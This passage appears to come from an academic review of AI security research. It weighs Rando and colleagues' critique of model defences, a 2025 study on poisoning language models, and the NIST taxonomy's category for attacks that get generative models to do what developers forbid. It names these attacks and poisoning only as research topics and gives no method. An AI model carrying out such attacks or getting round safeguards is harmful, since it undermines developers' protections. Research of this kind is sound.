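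The best-supported objection is that defences, such as Anthropic's filters, have improved. Rando and colleagues agree that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they see little improvement against the best attacks and worry that complicated, secret defences prevent outsiders from checking. Protection that works on average is useful against ordinary criminals, who may give up, but less useful where one successful attack could do great harm.

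The title of Rando and colleagues' paper overstates the case. The poisoning study by Souly, Rando and colleagues later in 2025 showed that careful experiments are possible at moderate size, and by 2026 others had proved the first guarantees for generated text. The paper also draws too sharp a contrast with the past. Spam filtering never had an exact definition of security, and the Dagstuhl participants were already asking for one in 2012. But Rando and colleagues are right that measurement has become harder, because people can disagree about whether a model's answer is harmful, whereas a spam filter either passes a message or blocks it.

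The 2025 NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues keeps most of the Berkeley group's 2006 categories, which have lasted better than most of the defences. It adds a category for attacks that get a generative model to help with something its developer has forbidden.

Rando and colleagues want researchers to state whether they are studying a real danger or a scientific question. For a real danger, showing that an attack works can be enough, even if nobody can define the harm precisely. For scientific questions, they recommend narrow problems with exact definitions, such as the ten that Nelson and colleagues listed in 2010.
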